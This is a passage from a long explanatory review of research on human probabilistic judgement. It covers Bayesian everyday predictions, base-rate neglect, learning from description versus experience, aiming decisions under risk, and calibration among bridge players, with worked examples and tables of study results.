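The students' guesses were closer to the original model than to the alternative at every position. They seem to have known roughly how long poems are, but either did not know where favourite lines fall or did not think to use that knowledge. Their guesses were still fairly far from both models' predictions. After line 67, for example, they expected 28 more lines, while the original model gives 19. The alternative also has weaknesses, since Marcus and Davis call their data noisy and had only 50 passages centred beyond line 12. Films raise a similar difficulty because they earn much of their money early, so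 a figure heard at a random moment in a film's run is probably closer to the final total than the multiplier of 1.5 implies.

### One person's knowledge or a crowd's

Each student made only one prediction about each quantity, so the best guesses matched the median of a group. This doesn't show that individual students knew the probabilities, as the question about marriage illustrates. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had to leave it out of the analysis because 52% of the students answered that the marriage would last "forever", which they note is about the proportion of marriages that do not end in divorce. The students looked well informed as a group, but none of them had said that a marriage has a 52% chance of lasting.

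Mozer, Pashler and Homaei made this objection in 2008. They proposed that each person remembers only a few cases, perhaps two. Asked about a 50-year-old man, the person ignores any remembered lifespan below 50 and gives the smallest of the rest. If none is left, the person adds a fixed percentage to the man's age. Someone who remembers a grandfather who died at 62 and a neighbour who died at 91 would answer 62 for every man younger than 62, and 91 for men between those ages. This person is not well calibrated, but different people remember different cases, so the answers of a crowd form a smooth curve. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) report in *The Wisdom of Individuals* that this model, with just two remembered cases per person, reproduced the students' medians more precisely than the Bayesian model did.

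Lewandowsky and colleagues tested the objection by asking each person many times. Their 35 participants, from universities in Australia and Louisiana, made 20 predictions about each of eight quantities, in mixed order. Each answer set the upper limit for the next question about the same quantity. If a participant predicted that a man would live to 80, the next question about lifespan gave a man's age as a random number up to 80.

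Under this arrangement, anyone who relies on two fixed memories gets stuck on one answer. Once the person in the example above has answered 62, every later man will be 62 or younger, so the answer will always be 62. In simulations of the two-memory model, at least 94% of simulated people were stuck on one answer after ten rounds for five of the six quantities the researchers analysed, and 77% were stuck for film earnings.

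A person who knows the whole distribution answers differently. In each round, the computer picks a point within the person's last total, and the person answers with a total drawn from those that could have produced that point, each in proportion to its probability given the point. If the person's answers already occur as often as they believe such totals occur in the world, the new answers will have the same distribution. Under fairly mild conditions, repeated rounds lead to this distribution from any starting point, so the later answers should reveal what the person believes.

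Over the last ten rounds, 34 of the 35 participants gave higher predictions for film earnings when the figure so far was higher, and 32 did so for each of poems and pharaohs. The evidence was weaker for lifespans and running times, where 9 and 16 people showed no rise, but even a well-informed person should give nearly the same answer across a wide range of those figures. For every extra unit in the question, the average prediction rose by 0.86 for film earnings but only 0.13 for running times, so people were not applying one rule of thumb to everything.

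For four of the six quantities, the Bayesian model also matched the pooled distribution of later answers better than the two-memory model did. The two-memory model was slightly closer for poems and lifespans. Because this comparison again combined everyone's answers, it is weaker evidence against the objection than the results for individuals.

The experiment rules out the idea that people rely on the same few memories for every question. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that a person might still have a large store of cases and recall a different few for each question. Over many questions, that person's answers would look the same as those of someone who consults the whole store every time. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a study by Vul and Pashler, which concluded that one person's repeated guesses behave like draws from an internal probability distribution. If so, a person may know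 much more than any single answer reflects, but could still be overconfident, since a few recalled cases usually cover less than the full range of possibilities.

*Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2011) further supports the Bayesian account. The experiments varied people's prior knowledge and the number of observations they received, using both written descriptions and direct experience of prediction problems. People combined what they knew with what they observed roughly as the Bayesian model predicts, and the results ruled out some simple rules of thumb as explanations.

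None of these participants stated a probability, though, and people can make good single guesses while being poorly calibrated. Someone may correctly put the middle of the distribution of reigns at 16 years and still be badly wrong about how often a reign lasts more than 40. The chained predictions give some idea of the spread people had in mind, and Lewandowsky and colleagues found that it did not match the real spread for film earnings or pharaohs' reigns.

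## The same probability problem, read or experienced

Judging a particular case means combining what you know about how common something is with evidence about the case itself. A doctor who knows that a disease is rare, for example, still has to decide how far a positive test should change her mind. In the 1960s, many psychologists thought that people did this fairly well, but by the end of the 1970s the usual view was that they did it badly. Part of the reason may be that people in the earlier experiments usually watched events happen, while people in the later ones read about them.

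### Intuitive statisticians

In 1967 the psychologists Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments in which people estimated averages, judged correlations or revised probabilities. They called people intuitive statisticians and concluded that the rules of probability give "a good first approximation for a psychological theory of inference" (quoted in Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021, *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*). Ward Edwards, who founded this line of research, wrote that people's judgements differed in the right directions, though not always by the right amounts.

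In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky rejected the view that people are even approximately Bayesian, concluding that a person weighing evidence is "not Bayesian at all". They thought people instead relied on a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, such as judging how likely a man is to be an engineer by how much he resembles a typical one. In 1973 they wrote that these shortcuts "sometimes yield reasonable judgments and sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors".

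Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini went further in 1994, proposing as a simple law that any intuition about probability, from anyone not specifically taught the subject, is more likely to be wrong than right. The pessimists also reached a larger audience. By August 2020, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 summary of their case had more than 15,000 citations in one database, while Peterson and Beach's review had fewer than 500.

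### A positive test and a bag of chips

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test detects every case, but it also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill will test positive, and so will about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. Only 1 in 51 of the people with a positive result is ill, or about 2%. Bayes's rule gives the same answer:

P(ill | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

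Someone who forgot the base rate, and reasoned as if illness and health were equally common, would get 95%. Giving too little weight to the base rate is called base-rate neglect, and experts do it too. *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?* (Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 24 experienced physicians read that 0.3% of people have colon cancer and that a screening test detects half of the cases and gives a false alarm for 3% of healthy people. The chance of cancer after a positive result is about 5%. The physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, the most common answer was 50%, and only one physician got it right.

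Edwards used a different kind of problem. One bag holds 70 red chips and 30 blue, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. A coin toss decides which bag to use. The experimenter then draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly blue one. The four blue chips therefore cancel out four of the red ones, which leaves four red:

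odds of the mostly red bag = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

That is a probability of 97%. People typically adjust their estimates in the right direction but by too little, which Edwards called conservatism. For example, someone who treated those four remaining chips as only two would arrive at odds of about 5.4 to 1, or 84%.

Random error could produce both conservatism and base-rate neglect, even though the first means clinging to the starting odds and the second means forgetting them. If people's answers scatter and the right answer is close to one end of the scale, most of the error has to fall towards the middle. An answer that should be 97% tends to come out lower, which looks like conservatism, and an answer that should be 2% tends to come out higher, which looks like base-rate neglect. Lejarraga and Hertwig credit this point to Ido Erev and colleagues. Random error alone would not make 50% the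 physicians' most common answer, though some of them may have used it to mean that they didn't know.

Neither label fits most individual answers. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) analysed answers to a wide range of abstract written problems. About 12% of the answers agreed with Bayes's rule, 5% ignored the base rate and 25% lay somewhere between the two. The other 57% fell outside that range. Participants gave the base rate an average weight of 0.45, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means giving it full weight, so they used base rates, but less than they should have.

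### From drawing chips to answering questionnaires

Edwards's participants saw the chips one at a time and revised their estimate after each. After the twelfth chip they learned which bag the chips had come from, then started again with new bags. In one experiment each person made 480 estimates, and some people gave their answers by dividing 100 washers between two pegs. The participants were practising numerical estimates, with feedback on the outcome at the end of each round.

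Kahneman and Tversky presented the same problem in writing. Their participants read about two decks of cards and a sample that somebody had supposedly drawn, then wrote down one probability. In the later engineer–lawyer problem, people read short personality sketches, supposedly taken at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Kahneman called this approach the psychology of single questions. It required no chips or laboratory, and he could analyse one day's answers early the next morning.

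Lejarraga and Hertwig checked whether these examples were typical by coding the methods of 163 experiments from the 1967 review and 30 that Kahneman and Tversky published between 1971 and 1973.

| | Experiments in the 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
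| Median number of answers per person | 77.5 | 3 |
| Offered payment or another reward | 37% | 33% |

Later researchers mostly followed the newer pattern. In 70 articles on Bayesian reasoning published after 1974, the median number of answers per person was 7, and practice and feedback were rare. Lejarraga and Hertwig conclude that the shift from experience to description explains much of the change in psychologists' opinion of people's intuitive judgement. Schulze and Hertwig make the same argument and extend it to the question of why infants and apes seem to succeed where adults fail.

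The table shows that the methods changed, but not that the conclusions changed as a result. Lejarraga and Hertwig accept that comparing accuracy in the original studies cannot settle this. Edwards plotted hundreds of estimates for each of five people, while Kahneman and Tversky reported the median answer of about 56 people to each problem. The two sides also judged by different standards. Edwards was content if people roughly followed Bayes's rule, whereas Kahneman and Tversky designed problems to reveal which shortcut people used instead.

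The early experiments also combined description with experience. Edwards told his participants what each bag contained and that a coin toss would determine which one was used, so they learned the base rate from a description and experienced only the draws. Conservatism appeared in people who had made hundreds of estimates with feedback, so this kind of practice did not eliminate it.

### Changing only the format

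Experiments that give people the same problem in both forms provide better evidence. Some of the earliest appear in a 1996 review by Jonathan Koehler, which Lejarraga and Hertwig summarise. In one, people looked at photographs of strangers and guessed whether each was for or against the use of seat belts. When 80% of the strangers were in favour, people who learned the right answer after each guess came to guess "in favour" about 80% of the time. Those who got no feedback guessed it about half the time.

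The first group had clearly picked up the base rate, since their guesses followed it closely, but they didn't make the best use of it. If the photographs gave no clue to the answer, guessing "in favour" every time would be right 80% of the time, while guessing it for 80% of the photographs would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Hogarth and Soyer, in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (2011), examined more broadly when experience gives better judgements of probability than description does. For the article's working paper, *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (2010), they designed tasks to use people's ability to take in frequencies one event at a time. Participants answered seven well-known problems, with and without seeing simulated outcomes one after another.

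One of these was the maternity-ward problem, in which people judge whether a small or a large hospital has more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys. If the small hospital has 15 births a day and the large one has 45, and boys and girls are equally likely, this happens on about 15% of days at the small hospital and 7% at the large one. Working this out takes some statistics, but anyone who watches enough simulated days will see that the small hospital has more of them. Schulze and Hertwig report that simulated experience drastically improved people's answers, whether or not they knew any statistics.

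Two studies from 2017 applied the idea to medical tests. In *Experienced Probabilities Increase Understanding of Diagnostic Test Results*, Armstrong and Spaniol gave 80 younger and 80 older adults information about screening for two invented diseases. Some read statistics, while others watched a slideshow of patients showing each one's test result and whether they had the disease. Everyone then estimated how likely a person with a positive result was to be ill, and how likely a person with a negative result was to be healthy. Lejarraga and Hertwig report that the average error was about five times larger among the readers, and that experience helped both age groups. Wegier and Shaffer likewise found that simulated outcomes improved people's understanding of prenatal screening for Down syndrome.

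*Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2022) reports the largest effects. The study tested 100 children aged 8 to 11 and 100 adults. Half of the participants read each problem. For the other half, an experimenter shuffled a deck of cards, each standing for one case, and laid them on the table one by one. Two of the four problems required Bayes's rule. The other two tested the conjunction rule, under which two things together cannot be more likely than either alone. People often break this rule when a description fits a stereotype, for instance by judging that a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

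| Correct answers | Read | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Children, Bayesian problems | 3% | 53% |
| Adults, Bayesian problems | 18% | 79% |
| Children, conjunction problems | 19% | 84% |
| Adults, conjunction problems | 48% | 95% |

Children who saw the cards did far better than adults who read the text. Answers to the Bayesian problems counted as correct only if they matched the exact answer, rounded to a whole number.

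These experiments measured whether people could find one right answer, not whether they were calibrated over many judgements. A more relevant 2019 study by Camilleri and Newell, cited in Schulze and Hertwig's review, found that people were better calibrated when predicting from experience than from description.

### Counts on paper

Written problems also become easier if they give counts instead of percentages. The disease problem could say, "Out of every 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive. Of the other 999, about 50 also test positive." The answer is about 1 in 51. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies because a person who met the cases one by one would end up with the same tallies. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to multiply by it.

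McDowell and Jacobs's review of 20 years of research, cited by Schulze and Hertwig, found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points. That is a big improvement on the 4% of adults who succeed with percentages, but about three-quarters still get the wrong answer. *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* (Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2016) disputes that the format helps outside the laboratory.

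Natural frequencies are still descriptions, however closely they resemble experience. Someone else has observed the cases, sorted them and written down the totals. The reader has to trust the author and understand the numerals, so an infant or an ape could not use natural frequencies. The totals also leave out the order in which the cases came and how the author found them.

Their success raises the question of how much of the benefit of experience comes from living through events and how much from having counts. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave children pictures in which a small symbol stood for each person, so the children could find the answer by counting. They define a Bayesian intuition as an exactly correct answer from someone who has never been taught probability. Second-graders gave such answers on 22% to 32% of the problems, fourth-graders on 50% to 60%, and children with dyscalculia,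 a learning disorder that affects arithmetic, on 50%.

The fourth-graders did about as well as the children in the card experiment, whose average age was nine and who solved 53%. The comparison is rough because the problems were different, but it suggests that watching the cards come out one at a time may have helped little beyond letting the children count them. Schulze and Hertwig call for an experiment that compares the two directly.

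### Is the experienced version just easier?

Schulze and Hertwig argue against the idea that people do better with experienced problems only because those problems are less demanding. They say that the underlying rule is the same in both versions, and that a stream of separate cases should, if anything, be harder to handle than a summary because it strains memory and attention more.

That second reply doesn't work for their own card experiment. The experimenter laid out the cards in groups by outcome and left them on the table. Participants also had the summary numbers and answered with a count ("so many out of so many"), while the readers had to give a probability. For a problem like the disease one, a child only had to count the cards for people who were ill and tested positive, then the cards for everyone who tested positive. Schulze and Hertwig acknowledge that the cards probably helped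 by simplifying the computation.

Other evidence favours the objection. Schulze and Hertwig report that when researchers carefully matched the difficulty of written gambles and equivalent tasks involving perception or movement, people sometimes did about equally well on both. Armstrong and Spaniol's slideshow is harder to dismiss, because the patients appeared one after another instead of in sorted piles. Even there, the researchers had chosen the cases to be representative, which a doctor's first hundred patients may not be.

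The objection seems partly right, but it also weakens the case against intuition. If people fail a written problem mainly because they can't multiply and divide percentages, their failure is weak evidence about how they would treat a base rate they had learned for themselves. The card experiment shows that people with no special training can reach the right answer when all the cases are in front of them, but not that they could do so from memory, with cases scattered over several years.

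### Errors that experience can leave or create

Experience can also distort judgements, especially about rare events. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, compared the choices of people who read the odds of gambles with those of people who sampled the outcomes. For outcomes with a probability of 5% or less, the two groups' choices differed by 13 percentage points on average. People tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are after reading the odds, and less likely than they are after sampling.

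A small sample often misses a rare event. If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, a doctor who has seen 500 people from the general population has about a 61% chance of never having seen a case. She would judge how common the disease is better from a written base rate than from her own experience.

Even fair samples can encourage a false belief. After three heads in a row, many people expect a tail. This is the gambler's fallacy, since the next toss is still as likely to be heads as tails. In any four tosses, four heads are therefore as likely as three heads followed by a tail. But runs of four heads tend to bunch together, because five heads in a row contain two such runs. As a result, a person who watches 20 tosses has a 52% chance of never seeing four heads in a row, but only a 25% chance of never seeing three heads followed by a tail. Schulze and Hertwig cite this argument, by Ulrike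 Hahn and Paul Warren, to suggest that the fallacy may come from ordinary experience of short sequences.

Occasionally the experts have made the mistake. Basketball players and fans have long believed in the "hot hand", a spell when a player is more likely than usual to score. For decades psychologists called this an illusion, because players seemed no more likely to score after a hit than after a miss. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a flaw in that comparison. Suppose a player always has an even chance of scoring and takes three shots. For each possible sequence that includes a shot after a hit, one can calculate the share of such shots that score. These shares average 5/12, or about 42%, not 50%. A player who scores half the time after a hit is therefore doing better than expected. Lejarraga and Hertwig report that Miller and Sanjurjo found a real hot hand when they reanalysed the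 original data with this in mind.

Something like conservatism can also return when people gather their own evidence. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment* compared participants who sampled cases until they chose to stop with others who read a summary of the same cases. Both groups judged how strongly two things went together. Those who had sampled gave more moderate judgements, apparently because their estimates of the frequencies had shifted towards the middle. Since both groups had the same facts, the difference came from how they had learned them.

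### Learning which information to use

Practice can also teach people which information to ignore. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) describes an experiment that Gershman and Ishita Dasgupta published with colleagues in 2020. Some participants practised on problems with informative evidence and uninformative base rates, and others on problems with informative base rates and weak evidence. Both groups then answered the same test problems. The first group had learned in effect to ignore base rates, and made mistakes on problems where the base rate mattered most. The second group made the opposite mistake when the evidence was strong.

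For example, suppose someone practises with two bags of chips, one 90% red and the other 90% blue. A coin always chooses the bag, so the base rate doesn't help and the person can judge by the chip's colour alone. The experimenter then switches to bags that are only 60% red and 60% blue, and uses the mostly red one nine times out of ten. If a blue chip comes out, the odds that it came from the mostly red bag fall from 9:1 to 6:1, which is still 86%, but a person who goes only by the chip will say 40%.

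A person with the opposite training would have learned to say "about 90%" whatever the chip's colour, which is close enough while the chips are weak evidence. If the strongly coloured bags then return, with the mostly red one still in use nine times out of ten, a blue chip lowers the probability of the mostly red bag to 50%, but this person will still say something close to 90%.

Gershman proposes that applying Bayes's rule afresh to every problem would take too much effort, so the mind learns a shortcut from problem to answer. The shortcut has limited capacity and works best for the kinds of problem a person meets often. This would help to explain why people are worse at problems with unbelievable numbers. In a 2017 study that Gershman cites, people strayed further from Bayes's rule when a medical problem included numbers such as a false alarm rate of 80% among healthy people, or a pneumonia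 rate of 50% in the population.

It could also explain how the same mind produces both base-rate neglect and conservatism, since which one a person shows would depend on what they have practised. Lejarraga and Hertwig knew of no single mental strategy that would produce both. Gershman is describing his own work, and a laboratory practice session is much shorter than a career, but the experiment has the advantage that the researchers chose what each group practised.

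If the account is right, judgements that experience has made accurate in one setting can be badly wrong in another. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients are ill, a doctor using the test with 5% false alarms can ignore the base rate and still be right to feel 95% sure after a positive result. If she moves to a screening programme where 1 person in 1,000 is ill, the same result should leave her only 2% sure, which she will not have learned from her years at the clinic.

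## Aiming at targets when a miss is costly

People have far more practice at moving their hands than a doctor has at interpreting any test. Nobody points or throws in exactly the same way twice, so every aimed movement is a gamble. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* gives the example of a penalty kick in football. A shot close to the post is hard for the goalkeeper to reach, but only a consistent player should try it. A less consistent player will keep hitting the post or missing the goal, and does better to aim nearer the middle. The best aim depends on how much one's own movements vary, which people can learn only by moving and seeing what happens. Schulze and Hertwig therefore group such decisions with choices from experience, along with inference problems that people learn about through experience instead of from a written description.

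### Where to aim

Zhang and colleagues describe a laboratory game that the psychologists Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy made from this problem. Participants had to touch a screen quickly. A touch inside a green circle about 18 mm wide earned 100 points. A red circle of the same size lay against the green one or overlapped it, and a touch inside it lost 100 or 500 points. A touch in the overlap counted for both circles, and a touch outside both scored nothing. Participants knew the payoffs and could see the circles, but had to rely on experience to judge how widely their touches scattered.

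The model treats each possible aim point as a gamble:

average winnings = sum over all regions of (payoff × chance of landing there)

The best aim point is the one with the highest average score. For a simpler, one-dimensional example, suppose a touch earns 1 point if it lands between 0 and 20 mm along a line, loses 5 points if it lands below 0, and scores 0 beyond 20 mm. The player's touches follow a bell curve around the aim point with a standard deviation of 5 mm, so about two-thirds of them land within 5 mm of it.

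| Aim point | Penalty | Reward | Beyond the reward area | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 5.5% | 93.7% | 0.8% | 0.66 |
| 10 mm (centre) | 2.3% | 95.4% | 2.3% | 0.84 |
| 12 mm | 0.8% | 93.7% | 5.5% | 0.90 |
| 15 mm | 0.1% | 84.0% | 15.9% | 0.83 |

Aiming at 12 mm instead of the centre gives slightly fewer rewards, but it removes almost two-thirds of the penalties.

To find the exact optimum, imagine moving the aim a hair's breadth further from the penalty area. A few touches that would have landed just below 0 now earn 1 point instead of costing 5, a gain of 6 each. A few others slip past 20 mm and lose 1 point each. At the best aim point these effects cancel out, so touches must be six times as dense at the far edge as at the near one. For a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, this gives

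best aim = 10 + (s²/20) × ln 6

A player with a scatter of 5 mm should aim at about 12.2 mm. A steadier player with a scatter of 2.5 mm should aim at 10.6 mm, almost at the centre. A player with a scatter of 10 mm should aim at 19 mm, right beside the far edge. That player would lose 0.11 points per touch on average by aiming at the centre, and win 0.37 by aiming at 19 mm.

### How close people came

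The participants in the circle game shifted their aim away from the red circle and won between 92.0% and 106.9% of what the model predicted for a player with their scatter who always chose the best aim point. Scores above 100% are possible because the prediction is an average and a player can be lucky. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, people moved their aim away from the penalty circle by similar amounts whether it was above, below, left or right of the target.

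People can also balance speed against accuracy. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) first measured how much each person's accuracy suffered under four different time limits. They then used targets whose value fell steadily to zero, so that a slower touch was more likely to hit but earned less. The performance of 13 of the 16 participants was indistinguishable from the best possible.

People whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from optimal can still be aiming at the wrong point. In *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014) give an example in which the reward and penalty are both 100 points. The best aim point earns about 88 points per touch. Someone who aims somewhat too far from the penalty area earns about 85, and the usual statistical test would still class that person as optimal. The test would detect only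 a much more cautious player, who earns 63.

Misjudging one's own scatter can have just as little effect on winnings. If the player with a 5 mm scatter believed it was 2.5 mm, they would aim at 10.6 mm and still win 97% of the maximum. If they believed it was 10 mm, they would aim at 19 mm and win only 65%. Zhang and colleagues calculated a similar asymmetry for the circle game. Players who believed their standard deviation was half its true value would win 96% of the maximum, while those who believed it was double would win 74%. People who were badly overconfident about their aim could therefore have scored as well as the real participants did.

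The standard also doesn't penalise people for scatter they could have avoided, since it compares them with an ideal player who has the same scatter. Jarvstad and colleagues had people choose between a small target and a large one and then try to hit the one they chose. Participants would have been more precise if they had made the best use of their time, but the usual analysis could still have classed them as optimal. Whether they met the standard also depended on task details that would have made no difference to an ideal player.

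### Does practice help?

People don't always aim well, even after a lot of practice. In the experiment behind *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, participants tried to press a button 2.3 seconds after a signal. They earned up to 100 points for pressing close to that moment but nothing if they were late, so they needed to aim early by an amount that depended on how much their timing varied. After each press they saw their timing error, their points and their running total. Their planning was still worse than optimal after 2,250 presses over nine days.

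Those participants saw their errors only one at a time, so they might not have known clearly how much their movements varied. But a later reaching experiment, *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, let people observe this variation, and they still did not aim any better.

People do much better with two circles than in other tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a simple intuitive strategy may explain this success. The best aim point in the two-circle game lies inside the green circle, on the line through both centres, so a player only has to shift their aim away from the red circle. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues with one reward circle and two penalty circles, the best aim point fell inside one of the penalty circles, and people did worse. The button task may be difficult for a similar reason, because the highest payoff is right next to the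 point where the payoff drops to nothing.

### Judging a target without reaching for it

If people know how their touches scatter, they should be able to say which of two targets they would hit more often. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 18 people, who first made 300 quick touches at a circle 14 mm wide. They then made 1,000 choices between a circle and a long, thin rectangle, without reaching for either. They knew that at the end they would try to hit a few of their chosen targets, for a dollar each.

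Eight of the 18 chose as if they were comparing only the areas of the targets. Area is a poor guide to the chance of a hit, because touches cluster around the middle of a target and much of a rectangle's area is far from there. A player whose scatter is 4 mm in every direction would hit a circle with an area of 64 square millimetres 47% of the time, but would hit a 4 by 16 mm rectangle, which has the same area, only 37% of the time.

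The other ten took account of the clustering, and many had a fairly good idea of how large their scatter was overall. But eight of these ten chose as if the spread were the same in both directions, when everyone's touches spread more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44. A player whose scatter has that shape and the same overall size as before would hit the 4 by 16 mm rectangle about 41% of the time if it stands upright and 32% if it lies on its side, but someone who imagines a round scatter will think the two equally easy.

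Zhang and colleagues then trained 12 new people with 600 touches instead of 300. Two still went by area, and most of the rest still underestimated how elongated their scatter was. In a final round, the participants reached for each target straight after choosing it and saw where their finger landed. Nobody went by area in this round, so feedback on targets of many shapes had corrected the crudest error, which hundreds of touches at a single circle had not always done. But the feedback mostly failed to correct their idea of the scatter's shape, and half of the group now underestimated how large their scatter was, which is a form of overconfidence.

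When the participants chose without reaching, they may have found it hard to imagine a movement they were not about to make, although Zhang and colleagues note that people did well at such hypothetical choices in earlier studies.

### The same odds as a gamble

Choosing between gambles means weighing a better chance against a bigger prize, not just ranking the chances. In *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009) gave the same people the same gambles in two forms. One was written, with the chances as numbers. In the other, each gamble was a target with a prize for hitting it, sized so that the person's chance of hitting it matched the chance in the written version.

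The main experiment used 120 pairs of gambles, with chances from 20% to 96% and prizes from $30 to $150. Wu and colleagues give the example of a choice between a 96% chance of $30 and an 80% chance of $36. Another pair has the same prizes, but the chances are a quarter as large, 24% and 20%. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person who prefers the $30 gamble in the first pair should also prefer it in the second, because both chances have shrunk by the same factor. People who switch are not weighting the prizes by their stated probabilities.

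To measure the distortion, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve that turns the true probability *p* into the weight it seems to carry in a person's choices:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^g)

If *g* is 1, the weight equals the probability. If *g* is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. With *g* = 0.7, a 20% chance counts as 25% and a 90% chance as 81%. A *g* above 1 has the opposite effect, so with *g* = 1.3 the same chances count as 16% and 95%.

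With the written gambles, people gave small chances too much weight and large ones too little, as researchers usually find. With the targets, the same people did the opposite. How they valued the money did not differ consistently between the two tasks. The reversal explains why they took more risks when choosing between targets. A person with *g* = 0.7 who values each dollar equally will take a 96% chance of $30 over an 80% chance of $36, while one with *g* = 1.3 will choose the 80% chance.

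*Comparison of the Distortion of Probability Information in Decision Under Risk* (Glaser, Trommershäuser and colleagues, 2012), which Maloney also co-wrote, had a different result. It used a video game in which bullets zigzagged across the screen towards rectangles and often missed. Over hundreds of practice trials, players learned how the chance of a hit depended on a rectangle's size. They then chose between a large rectangle worth $1 and a small one worth $2, and between written gambles with the same odds. Medical Xpress' *Practice makes perfect, but not when it comes to decisions about risk* (2012) reports that the players misused probability in the same way in both tasks. Maloney said that the distortion remained even in an expert at the game.

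In the first experiment the uncertainty came from the participants' own hands, and in the second it came from the computer. If this difference explains the conflicting results, people may treat chances that depend on their own skill differently from chances they merely watch. But Wu's comparison alone cannot establish this. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* points out that the targets differed from the written gambles in the source of the uncertainty and also showed it as a width instead of a number.

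### Distorted weights or mistaken estimates?

Both studies assumed that people knew their chances of hitting a target and then gave those chances the wrong weight when choosing. People may instead have misjudged the chances. Someone who thinks a 20% shot is a 16% shot, and weights it correctly, will make the same choices as someone who knows it is 20% but weights it as if it were 16%.

Jarvstad and colleagues separated these possibilities in a 2013 experiment, which idiolect's blog post *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good* (2015) summarises. Participants practised aiming at targets and doing arithmetic, with difficulty varying in both. They also picked the targets and sums they thought they would get right a given share of the time, such as 50% or 75%. Then they chose between gambles on targets, gambles on sums and written gambles, all with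 matching odds.

When Jarvstad and colleagues used the true odds, they found that people gave small chances too little weight when aiming and too much in written gambles, as Wu and colleagues had found. But the weights became similar when they used people's own estimates instead. The apparent difference in how people treated risk came mainly from how likely they thought they were to succeed. On this account, people underestimated their chances of hitting the hardest targets, even though they had just been practising.

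Jarvstad and colleagues also dispute the idea that people are good at acting under uncertainty and bad at reasoning about it. Their participants made about the same proportion of best choices in all three tasks, and did better when a wrong choice would lose them more. A person's results in one task predicted their results in another better than the other task's average did. The supposed gap may be largely due to how researchers score performance. Researchers on movement usually measure the share of possible winnings people earn, so small errors matter little, while researchers on written gambles often look for any violation of the rules of rational choice. *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions* notes that Wu and colleagues found people breaking one of those rules in both movement tasks and written gambles.

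The 2013 estimates are better evidence about calibration than the winnings. A player who aims at 12 mm in the one-dimensional game acts as if the risk of a penalty there is small, and it is, at 0.8%. If asked, the same player might say "5%" or have no number to give. Experience can fit people's actions to probabilities they have never put into words, but when people in experiments had to choose between gambles or estimate their chances, they made errors that the aiming scores had not shown.

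## Expert and amateur bridge players

Players in aiming games seldom have to state their chance of success. Gideon Keren asked bridge players to do so during play. *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987) reported that experts were well calibrated and amateurs were not. His study is part of the main evidence that experience can calibrate the probabilities people state as well as their actions.

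### A contract as a bet

Bridge is a card game for two pairs of partners. Each player gets 13 cards, and in each of 13 rounds, called tricks, everyone plays one card and the best card wins the trick for its side. Before play begins, the pairs bid against each other. The last bid becomes the contract, in effect a bet that the pair who made it will take at least a certain number of tricks. A contract of four hearts, for example, commits a pair to winning at least ten tricks with hearts as the strongest suit. One member of that pair, the declarer, plays both partners' cards while the other pair tries to defeat the contract.

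Bridge players have good reason to think about probabilities. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, explain that bidding a contract is usually worthwhile if it is likely enough to succeed, but higher-scoring contracts are harder to make. The defenders can also double a contract, which raises both the penalty for failure and the reward for success.

Straight after the bidding in Keren's study, each player privately wrote down the chance that the contract would succeed. At that point, players have heard the bids but seen only their own cards. They learn the result within minutes.

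| | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 28 |
| Deals | 28 | 24 of the same deals |
| Judgements | 448 | 672 |
| Average stated probability minus share of contracts that succeeded | −0.046 | +0.107 |
| Judgements that called the contract certain | 2.5% | 29.2% |
| Failures among contracts called certain | 0% | 22% |
| Doubled contracts that succeeded anyway | 1 of 26 | 8 of 17 |

On average, the experts' probabilities were about 5 percentage points too low and the amateurs' about 11 points too high. Four players judged each contract, so the experts' 448 judgements covered only 112 contracts and the amateurs' 672 only 168. With so few contracts, the experts' small error could easily be due to chance, but the amateurs' error is harder to explain that way. The amateurs, unlike the experts, also favoured their own side when judging a contract's chances.

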